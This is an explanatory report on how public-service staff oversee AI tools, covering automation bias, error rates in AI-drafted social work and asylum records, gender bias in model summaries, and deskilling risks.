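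Staff opinions are also an unreliable sign of whether a tool helps. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado of a language model that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and for their former employers. The officials who decide these claims rated the model highly, and questions written with its help were much better than those in the department's old files. But officials who worked without it during the trial wrote equally good questions just as quickly. Comparing the model only with the old files would have made it look responsible for the improvement.

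### What earlier studies found

Some of the best early evidence that staff can resist wrong scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced a risk score for the staff who take calls about suspected child abuse. It later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff often resisted the wrong scores. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the cases that staff passed on for investigation went on to receive services, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

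The Douglas County transcripts support the idea that caseworkers resist a score by using information it lacks. They also suggest that teams may reject scores simply because they are surprising. A team that did this would reject every surprising score that was wrong, even if it couldn't tell wrong scores from right ones. Resistance is evidence of skill only if staff accept right scores more often than wrong ones. The Allegheny screeners seem to have had some of this skill, but the Douglas County teams changed their minds so rarely that it is unclear whether they had it too.

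Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two public administration researchers, proposed that people follow AI advice selectively. As Gaudeul and colleagues summarise the idea, decision-makers give more weight to advice that confirms their biases and discount advice that contradicts them. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. Civil servants, whom the researchers tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show that pattern. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a study by Selten and others in which police officers followed advice when it matched their professional intuition.

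Later work confirms part of this. The Douglas County teams accepted every score that agreed with their reading of the case, without asking how the tool had reached it. There is no evidence that they were comparing the scores with a stereotype. The Joint Research Centre tested whether advice from a model gives people more scope to act on their own prejudices, and found no consistent sign that it does. Professionals who preferred one nationality favoured it about as much with a model as without one.

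Selective agreement is a particular problem for oversight because reviewers are most likely to miss the errors they would have made themselves. If a caseworker and a model both underestimate the same danger, she will find the model's score reassuring.

### How people come to miss errors

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, an elderly food stamps client in California asks whether she can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. She can, but the caseworker relies on a chatbot's wrong answer and tells her she can't. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. A caseworker might overlook a dangerous home because the family's risk score was only 2.

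Most experiments measure errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, because researchers can easily plant a wrong suggestion and see who accepts it. Errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the AI didn't flag, may matter as much in public services, and staff have fewer chances to notice them. Even if DWP agents carefully read every flagged request for a Universal Credit advance, they will not find fraud in the requests that the model let through.

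The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when doing so took extra work, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic decisions, cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have less to keep in mind at once and when they expect to answer for their decisions, but the Polish clerks expected to answer only for refusals.

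The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, can be just as dangerous. People reject advice that is better than their own judgement, sometimes because they have seen the system make mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

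### Why a more accurate system can be harder to oversee

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it applies to anyone who has to find a few wrong outputs among many correct ones. A reviewer who has found no errors in the last fifty files comes to expect none in the next, and will need stronger evidence before she objects.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often people encountered the cases they were looking for. As the cases became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, when only 10% of items were genuine cases, people missed more than half of them.

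Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed errors. When the researchers pooled several people's answers, the group usually did better than an individual, but at 10% prevalence it missed more. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors. If they decide by majority vote, the group will miss about 65%, because at least two of them must spot an error. If any one of them can stop an output, the group will miss only about 22%, because all three have to overlook the error. However, this rule also causes more false alarms, since any one reviewer can stop a correct output.

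Accuracy affects people's trust in automation as well as their expectations of it. In a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can leave claimants better off even if reviewers become worse at catching its errors. In a hypothetical benefits office, the old system gives 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. Reviewers catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. A new system gives only ten wrong recommendations in every 1,000, but reviewers check less carefully and catch three, so seven get through. Reviewers now catch 30% of errors instead of 70%, and they check about 333 recommendations for each error they find, up from about 14.

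A more accurate system is harder to oversee, but not necessarily more dangerous. It becomes more dangerous if the service responds by giving it more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper about supervising AI output, gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who calculate that an employer has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Public bodies usually buy such systems to save money on staff, so they are unlikely to raise supervisors' pay.

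The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, if a supplier fixes the obvious mistakes first and leaves the plausible ones. The low-prevalence experiments don't test this, because they change how common errors are but not how hard they are to spot.

### Do explanations, warnings and training help?

In the Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, professionals could see how the model had graded each of an applicant's characteristics. A man might get two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also warned professionals with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair model, and rated it as equally fair.

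The experiment shows that an accurate explanation and a plain warning can both fail with experienced people. It doesn't prove that explanations are useless, because no group received the same advice without one. The professionals may have thought gender was reasonable to consider, or they may have stopped reading the plus signs by the fourth pair.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiment, participants decided whether to grant parole, and explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which doesn't distinguish between accepting good and bad recommendations, so its fairness results are more useful here than its agreement results.

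A general warning that an AI system makes mistakes doesn't tell a reviewer which recommendations are wrong. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a warning makes a reviewer reject more recommendations without helping her choose which. On average, she will reject 19 more correct recommendations for every additional wrong one. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and that warnings can reduce trust in correct suggestions. A confidence score beside each suggestion is more specific, but it may not make people more accurate if they and the model tend to get the same questions wrong.

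Gosciak and colleagues are more hopeful about having the chatbot quote the relevant rule word for word. A caseworker who sees the rule on medical travel, for example, can check whether it applies to her client instead of guessing how far to trust the chatbot. They are still testing whether this improves accuracy. The result will depend on whether caseworkers have time to read the rule. Quoting also suits questions about regulations better than predictions about families, because there is no text to look up for a prediction.

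There is limited evidence on whether training helps, though official guidance often recommends it. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. All cadets at West Point learn about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and had a better sense of when to trust the algorithm.

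Kahn and colleagues did not assign people at random to West Point, and they accept that they can't prove training caused the difference. Cadets have chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The difference may come from who the cadets are, or from how seriously they take a military exercise. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by a modest 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and this was measured straight afterwards. After three hours of training in Douglas County, some caseworkers still could not explain what a score meant.

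### Why people follow advice too much in one place and too little in another

Studies disagree partly because they recruit different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

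Expertise alone can't explain how often people catch errors, because the Los Angeles caseworkers were experienced and accepted most of the wrong suggestions. How much people can find out for themselves seems to matter more.

| Study | What people could check the advice against | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues, child protection | The new allegation, the family's history and colleagues' opinions | Kept their own view almost every time |
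| De-Arteaga and colleagues, child protection calls | The caller's account and the family's records | Often resisted wrong scores |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending | A few facts about each applicant, and their own preferences | Followed strong advice slightly more often than chance |
| Gosciak and colleagues, benefits rules | Only their memory of the rules | Accepted most suggestions, right or wrong |
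| HCAMag, hiring | Candidates with equal credentials | Shifted their choices to match the bias |

People resisted advice most when they knew something the system did not, and followed it most when they had little other information. The recruiters and bankers fit this pattern less well, because they mostly ignored the model even though they had no facts that it lacked. They may have had enough detail to form an opinion, but not a good one. So people resist advice when they have a view of their own, and whether this catches errors depends on whether their view is better than the system's.

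This pattern comes from comparing studies that also differ in time, stakes and type of advice. A proper test would give the same staff the same advice and vary only how much they knew about the case.

The stakes affect which errors people let through. In Douglas County, both teams that changed their minds moved towards following up a report, and supervisors in Northampton mainly did more for the children with the highest scores. Staff who fear missing a child in danger will trust a high score when they are unsure. A wrongly high score is therefore more likely than a wrongly low one to change what happens to a family, which may face an investigation or lose a child to foster care as a result. Staff in a benefits office with a target for finding fraud could similarly be more inclined to accept a false flag.

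If reviewers' knowledge matters most, managers and panels who approve cases from the file are poorly placed to reject bad advice. Much like the Los Angeles caseworkers, they have a fluent suggestion in front of them and little to check it against.

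## What happens when social workers check records written by AI?

A social worker who checks an AI-drafted record of her own home visit can compare it with what she remembers and sometimes with a recording, which a manager who has only the file cannot do. Councils depend on this check. At Newcastle City Council, for example, the AI tool Magic Notes drafts a transcript and a summary of each recorded conversation in adult social care, and staff can edit both before they copy them into the council's case system. Social workers have caught some alarming mistakes while checking drafts, but nobody knows how many they have missed.

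### Comparing a draft with a conversation

A social worker can find false statements in a draft by reading it line by line, but to find omissions she has to start from the conversation and check whether the draft covers it. If a woman mentioned near the end of a visit that she had stopped taking her tablets, a draft that leaves this out still looks complete. Readers can easily mistake a fluent draft for a full account of the visit, whereas they know that a risk score leaves out nearly everything about a family.

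Looking for omissions also takes far longer than reading the summary. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript of an hour's conversation is about 9,000 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the transcript takes nearly 40 minutes to read and a 600-word summary takes two and a half. A social worker with five minutes to spare can read the summary carefully, but has to rely on memory to notice anything it leaves out.

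Reading an AI-written draft can change what a social worker remembers about a visit. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident that included a road sign. Some people then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign, and more than half of them later picked the wrong slide as the one they had seen. The experiment did not involve AI, but a social worker is in a similar position when she reads a plausible sentence about a visit from three days ago and has made many others since.

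AI also writes the transcript, so comparing a summary with it won't expose invented words that appear in both. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that the language models in some tools fill gaps where the sound is poor or nobody is speaking. The text then reads more smoothly but is more likely to contain something nobody said.

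Only the audio can confirm what was said, and Lefley says that some tools delete it within 30 days as standard. Deleting recordings protects people's privacy. But if a parent tells a family court months later, "I didn't say that", the judge has only the AI's version and what people remember. Lefley adds that some parents may dispute accurate records because they know the recording has gone.

Doctors have similar problems with AI tools. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found tools making these errors. A doctor can compare a drug name with the prescription, but a social worker has no such document for how a frightened child behaved when her stepfather came in. Even the audio may not help, since a review covered in Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital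 body language cues* (2026) warned that the tools may miss non-verbal cues, so the social worker has to add what she saw.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute held 39 interviews about these tools for *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study they published in February 2026. They spoke mostly to social workers who had used the tools with adults or children in England and Scotland, but also to senior council managers and experts from industry and universities. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care law.

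Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* In the most serious example, a draft stated that somebody had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although the conversation had not touched on suicide. The social worker noticed the statement and removed it before filing the note. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Christian policy charity CARE, states that such false warnings have appeared in official records, but the one Bruff described did not. A social worker had a good chance of catching this error, since few people would forget a conversation about suicide.

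Smaller errors do get through. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes an interviewee who had seen wrong names, and somebody talking about their cat, in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets, when the social worker wanted it to record that a child was distressed by their parents' intense arguments at home. A reviewer who deletes the harmless remarks about pets may well feel she has checked the draft, although it still omits the child's distress.

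Several social workers also found the drafts' language too formal and not focused enough on the person. One called the way her tool referred to children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

| Problem in the draft | Example from the interviews | How the social worker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned | She remembers no such conversation |
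| Wrong detail | Another person's name | She knows the family |
| Irrelevant content | A cat, or the weather | She can see it in the draft |
| Unsuitable language | Dehumanising words for a child | She can see it, if she knows good practice |
| Missing content | A child's distress at her parents' arguments | She has to remember it or go back to the transcript |

Everyone accepted that social workers must check the drafts, and carers in a survey presented at the same webinar strongly disliked the idea of unchecked drafts. But there was little agreement about what a check involves. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, which according to CASCAIDr could take an hour. Two minutes is too short to read the transcript of a long visit. A quick check may be reasonable for a note of a routine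 team meeting, but CASCAIDr attributes the quick checks to extreme time pressure, not to a judgement that the document mattered less.

CASCAIDr also reports that some interviewees saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. The researchers connect these differences to the uneven checking, in a passage that Rowley reproduces in *Scribe and Prejudice*. That makes sense, because someone who thinks the tool only records speech has no reason to check the record for things that nobody said.

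According to Bruff, no interviewee thought AI errors were getting into their own records, because they all felt confident in their checking. Yet some were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. They could all be right if people who agree to talk to researchers about AI are more careful than their colleagues. But social workers are also in a poor position to judge their own checking. They correct the errors they notice and don't know about the ones they miss, so they would feel equally confident whether they missed one a year or one a day.

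### What social workers gain

Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article named after the study, reports that the social workers were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic" about the tools. Social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, and documents take up much of the rest. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Several could now finish work on time, and one no longer turned on the laptop at weekends or late at night.

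The tools also let social workers look at the person speaking instead of a notebook. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that supervision meetings used to stop whenever somebody had to write down an action. Some staff estimated that these pauses took up 30% to 40% of complex meetings. A social worker in the Ada Lovelace study used the time she saved to message children about things like their day at school, beyond the contact the law required.

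This benefit depends on the person being comfortable with a recorder. Some children who had bad memories of police interviews disliked having a recorder in the room. Social workers also said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia.

Morgan's council turned to AI because it was short of staff. Its children and families workers were doing nine unpaid hours a week, and it could not afford more administrators without cutting frontline posts. It first tried Magic Notes in its adult support and protection team, where it found savings of up to nine hours a week. It has since trained 1,100 people and made the tool optional, and about 300 people use it regularly. Staff must edit every note, and first-line managers do extra checks. The council plans to repeat its study of staff time after a full year, which should give better evidence than the pilot's estimates because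 the pilot team had many vacancies.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, studied an earlier trial of Magic Notes in three English councils between April and September 2024. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that they analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 social care professionals in depth. A practitioner whose first language was not English and a neurodivergent practitioner both praised the tool. Staff had to correct inaccuracies and unwarranted assumptions in the drafts, which sometimes took a long time.

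Average time savings don't capture these accessibility benefits. A tool that saves most people ten minutes a day may allow a dyslexic social worker to stay in the job. The trial was better suited to finding such benefits than to measuring accuracy, because staff can reliably say whether writing has become easier but can't count the errors they overlooked.

AI can also prevent omissions. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI tool to four South Korean social workers who visit older people at home. After two weeks, the social workers reported that it had shown them information they had missed during the interviews. Four people is a tiny sample, but the result is plausible, because social workers who write up visits late in the evening from rough notes also leave things out. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly may, despite its errors, produce records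 at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

Checking an AI draft uses up some of the time it saves, and for short documents it can make the whole process slower than writing by hand. Suppose a social worker takes two hours to write an assessment by hand, or ten minutes to prepare and file an AI draft, before checking it. She saves 108 minutes if the check takes two minutes, and 50 if it takes an hour. But if she could have written a shorter note by hand in half an hour, using AI and checking the draft for an hour would take her 40 minutes longer. This may be why some of the most careful social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they saved no time.

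A council that measures only time saved will rate a social worker who checks a record in two minutes as its most successful user. One interviewee said her team discussed how they used the tool and how much time it saved more often than they discussed quality. A manager at another council wanted to test whether AI could help social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker argues that councils should set aside some of the time saved for checking and not count it as an efficiency saving.

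The published savings are large enough to make it difficult for staff to get time for checking. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that the council could cut the cost of time spent writing assessments and case notes by up to 50%. A National Audit Office case study covered by Scottish Legal News' *England* estimates that Justice Transcribe could save probation staff in England and Wales 450,000 hours a year. Once a finance department has budgeted for savings like these, staff who want an hour to check an assessment are asking it to give up some of them.

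### How often are the drafts wrong?

A single case of invented suicidal thoughts is enough to show that these tools can make this error, but we can't tell from interviews how often it happens. The interviewees might have filed a few hundred AI drafts between them or many thousands, and people remember a false report of suicidal thoughts better than a misspelt name. They also can't report errors they never noticed. Bruff said it was difficult to know how frequent the errors were, because most councils' evaluations focus on efficiency.

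Since April 2026, the Home Office has used a language model for a similar task, summarising transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so a failure might be anything from a missing reference to a mistake about who had threatened the claimant.

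*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype, used in Austrian nursing homes, that drafts care notes from audio. The project recorded 40 real interactions between care workers and residents, after four mock ones. All the summaries contained useful information, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content. This result appears worse than the previous one, but it covers irrelevant details, such as a remark about lunch, as well as errors, such as a false statement about medication.

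The share of summaries that contain an error depends heavily on their length. Suppose a summary makes thirty statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all thirty are right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%, so 26% of summaries will contain at least one error. If each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, that share rises to 79%. On the same assumptions, the Home Office's 22% would require fewer than one wrong statement in a hundred, so a supplier could truthfully advertise accuracy above 99% for a tool that makes errors in about a fifth of its summaries.

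A council can't tell from either result how accurate its own tool is. The Home Office starts from the transcript of a formal interview, while a social worker may be recording three people talking with a television on. The tools have also changed quickly. Kingston's early trial found misheard names, repetition and trouble with background noise, and the supplier added features to deal with them. A council would also need an error rate for records that staff write without AI, and few have one. Without it, a council that finds an error in 10% of AI drafts can't tell whether its records have got better or worse.

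### Differences that one draft can't reveal

In Sam Rickman's study of gender bias, which Parker described, the models summarised pairs of notes that differed only in the person's gender, so detecting bias did not depend on anybody noticing an error. The social workers who wrote the original notes may have been prejudiced, but both versions contained the same facts, so any consistent difference between the summaries must have come from the model.

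Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women. Suppose its summary says a woman is managing at home despite her limitations. Her social worker may remember her making tea with one hand on the worktop, and agree. It would be equally true that she has complex needs and is unable to stand unaided, which is closer to what the model might have written about a man. Checking the summary line by line wouldn't help, because no line is false. Parker similarly says that low-level gender bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

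It is uncertain how much this bias matters in practice, because Rickman compared the wording of summaries, not the help that councils gave people afterwards. The study also tested 2024 language models directly, without the instructions and filters that a commercial product adds. Since Llama 3 showed little of this bias, a supplier can avoid at least some of it by choosing its model well. But suppliers can also change models, and a social worker could not tell from one week's drafts that the new model described women differently.

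Speech recognition causes other inequalities. Bruff said that academic research shows the tools can do worse with some accents, speech impediments and people whose first language isn't English. Kingston found that poor audio and conversations with little detail led to inaccurate transcripts, and that the tool had limitations for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity. Social workers can see when a transcript is garbled, but they then need more time for the people who may be least able to correct the record themselves. An average checking time won't allow for that.

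### Reading the summary before the file

A social worker usually meets the person before reading the AI's account, but caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults, start with documents. Since 2026, an AI tool has summarised the evidence in referrals that employers and others submit through the service's online portal. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the official transparency record of the tool, which the service published in October 2026.

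The tool uses one model to caption images and another to search the documents for relevant passages. A language model then writes a summary that cites the source document for each point. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found. When a caseworker first opens the case, the tool attaches the summary. According to the official record, caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before".

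Reading the summary first could affect how caseworkers read the evidence. A caseworker who opens a 60-page file without a summary has to work out for herself what the allegation is, but if she has already read one, she may read the file to confirm it. If the summary describes a dispute between colleagues over shifts, she may skim past a sentence on page 41 about a resident who was afraid of one of them. The child protection teams in Douglas County formed their own view before they opened the risk score, and they almost never changed their minds after seeing it. The DBS, by contrast, offers the summary from the start, before caseworkers have formed a view.

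Illingworth worries most that the automated checks can't detect a missing passage. If the search never finds page 41, the summary can be faithful to everything the search did find and pass every check. A caseworker who clicks on each citation will find that it leads to the right place. She can discover the omission only by reading pages the summary doesn't cite.

An omission matters most when it makes a case look less serious, because if a misleading summary helps to close a serious case at the first stage, probably nobody will look at it again. At that stage, according to DBS's guide to its process, caseworkers decide whether the case falls within the service's legal powers, including whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm. If a misleading summary helps a weak case through, other people will look at it later, and anyone the service intends to bar has eight weeks to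 respond.

The official record lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and compulsory review of the source material as a safeguard, so Illingworth goes too far in suggesting that the service has decided these files aren't worth a person's time. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or 75 each. If they did nothing else, they would have about two hours per case. A 60-page file with 400 words on each page takes an hour and 40 minutes to read, so caseworkers could read everything in many cases but would have little time left to think or write. The obvious way for a caseworker who falls behind to catch up is to read only the summary.

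The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. It hasn't published an accuracy figure. Even a test with good results could miss rare but serious omissions. If the tool left out something decisive in 1% of cases, a test of 140 cases would have roughly a one in four chance of containing no such omission. At that rate, 12 referrals a month would be missing something decisive.

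### Does drafting less weaken the judgement that checking needs?

Bruff asks what it will mean for social workers to check records instead of writing them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same question about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which researchers still cite when someone proposes having a human supervise a machine. She observed that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then ask that operator to make sure the machine is working properly and to take over when it isn't.

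Bainbridge argued that this leaves operators with a harder job and worse preparation for it. People keep up a skill by using it, so operators who only watch will gradually lose the ability to step in. They also have to step in when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than the routine work the machine took away. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and warned that later operators would not have that experience. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to act, may need the greatest investment in training.

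Much of this fits social workers who edit assessments instead of writing them, and Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents. But Bainbridge's operators only watched a process, whereas social workers still make the visits, ask the questions and hear the answers, so they keep practising much of their skill however the paperwork is done.

How much a social worker loses by checking a draft instead of writing it depends on whether writing is just paperwork or part of the thinking. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, quoted by CARE, sees writing as part of how social workers make sense of what they have heard. To write that an old man is safe at home, a social worker has to decide what "safe" means for him, and she may realise while writing that she never asked how he manages at night. With a finished draft, she can agree that he is safe without making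 that decision, because the sentence is well put and nothing in it is wrong.

Morgan calls the technology a Dictaphone and a typist in one, a comparison that fits transcripts better than summaries. Social workers dictated notes for decades without any obvious loss of judgement, but they composed what the typist typed. A summary tool selects the content and generates the wording. Some tools, such as Magic Notes, also suggest actions. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* highlights the Ada Lovelace finding that some people use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans, and the law firm worries that AI may be shaping the detail of the decisions themselves.

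However, a lot of social work writing involves no thinking worth protecting, such as copying the same family history into four forms. If a tool does the copying and the social worker spends the time discussing the case with a colleague, her judgement may improve.

The best-known recent evidence that professionals can lose skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They included only examinations that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients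 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Something other than a loss of skill might explain the drop of six percentage points. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or go without it, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The size of the drop is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. And three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have got used to a highlighted box on the screen and looked less intently without it, a habit they could probably reverse.

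The comparison with social work is loose. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual task, and a laboratory can confirm afterwards whether the doctor was right. Nobody can confirm an assessment of an old man's safety in that way. The study also measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, whereas a social worker has to judge a draft the AI has written. Still, the study makes it harder to assume that experience alone will protect people's skills, and much of the confidence in social workers as reviewers rests on that assumption.

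According to CASCAIDr's summary of the Ada Lovelace study, there is almost no systematic evidence about how the tools affect professional skills. In the same study, some social workers let the tool record the conversation and then wrote the report themselves, while others edited the tool's summary. A council could compare these methods by assigning new staff to one or the other for a year, then giving both groups the same flawed drafts and the same recordings. It could then see whether staff who had written their own reports found more of what was missing from the drafts.

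## What is an "AI handler", and who does this work?

To compare those two groups of new staff, a council would need somebody to prepare the flawed drafts, mark the answers and change the training afterwards. A social worker with a full caseload would hardly have time for this. The person who does it could be called an "AI handler", meaning a member of staff whose job includes directing, checking and correcting AI tools for a service. The term is rare and its origin is unclear. People with older job titles already do much of this work.

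### A rare term

The term "AI handler" does not appear in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a report for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, which advises on good practice in care. Lacey drew on discussions with four technology suppliers and two sector organisations, and on a meeting on 5 August 2026 with 54 people from councils and adult social care. They widely supported keeping a human in the loop, but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy team. Lacey asks what training social workers, occupational therapists, support coordinators, managers and auditors each need. All of these roles existed before the tools arrived. Lacey was collecting concerns rather than surveying job titles, so some councils may have created new posts that nobody mentioned.

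The nearest British equivalent is probably the officer whom some London councils name as the human in the loop for a particular system, a trend that LOTI described. This job is narrower than looking after all of a service's AI tools. Say reports in *LOTI looks at ‘humans in the loop’ in AI deployments* that LOTI has begun a research project to give councils practical advice on the role.

Business writers have names for broader jobs. AB magazine's *The office politics of AI agents* describes "AI orchestrators", who decide which tasks suit people and which suit AI agents. Sogeti Labs, part of a technology consultancy, promotes the "Agent Manager", who reviews how agents fail, refines their prompts and decides when to restrict what they can do. It compares this person to a sales manager who is responsible for meeting a sales target. The Agent Manager both knows about the failures and has the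 power to act on them, which is often not true of any one person in social care. But councils have no measure comparable to sales figures for whether their records describe people fairly.

The term "handler" may also imply more control than these workers have. A dog handler can call the dog off, but many people who check AI drafts have no power to stop the tool.

### Who does which task

There is no standard division of this work between staff. Eichler (2026) reported that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute had found widely varying views about who was responsible for oversight. The table shows one possible division, based on what each group can see and has the authority to do.

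| Task | Who is best placed to do it | What they need from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing approved uses | Practice leaders, with senior managers' approval | Legal and technical advice, and frontline views on unsuitable conversations |
| Writing templates and prompts | Practice staff, with the technical team | Examples of good records from frontline staff |
| Checking each output | The frontline professional who was there | Time, and access to the transcript or recording |
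| Auditing samples | QA staff, with line managers checking their own teams | The source material as well as the finished record |
| Logging errors | Frontline professionals report them and QA staff keep the log | A form that takes a minute to fill in |
| Coaching colleagues | Line managers and experienced practitioners | Real examples from the log |
| Reporting faults to the supplier | The technical team | Evidence from QA staff that a fault keeps recurring |
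| Stopping the tool | The frontline professional for one conversation, a named senior manager for the whole service | A technical team that can switch it off the same day |

Where an employer doesn't choose the approved uses, each social worker decides for herself. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence AI in social work education* found that some employers encourage generative AI and provide guidance, some permit it without guidance, and others forbid it in work with the public. Oliver Bruff, the Ada Lovelace researcher, told the CELCIS webinar about "shadow adoption", in which social workers use tools outside any official pilot, such as a Copilot licence that covers the whole council. A QA officer can't audit AI drafts if she doesn't know that AI wrote them. A ban may not help. Lacey's contributors warned that withholding AI can push staff towards unmanaged use.

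Deciding what to use AI for also takes several kinds of expertise. People at Lacey's meeting wanted practice leaders, operational teams, IT, information governance, lawyers, procurement, equality staff and senior leaders to be involved. An AI handler could bring them together but could hardly replace them. Some councils ban transcription tools in statutory work, and some police forces ban them in meetings with social workers and children. Someone senior may therefore need to agree with the police before a joint meeting whether the social worker can record it.

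Errors may go unlogged, because a social worker who corrects a draft has solved her own problem and has little reason to tell anyone. The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a draft page for civil servants, says that people who find inaccurate, biased or harmful content in an in-house tool must report it to the development team. If the council has bought the tool, somebody has to collect the reports and chase the supplier. Suppliers told Lacey that they offer training, troubleshooting and help with templates, so they already do part of a handler's work. But a supplier has an interest in making its product look reliable, so the council has good reason to keep its own log.

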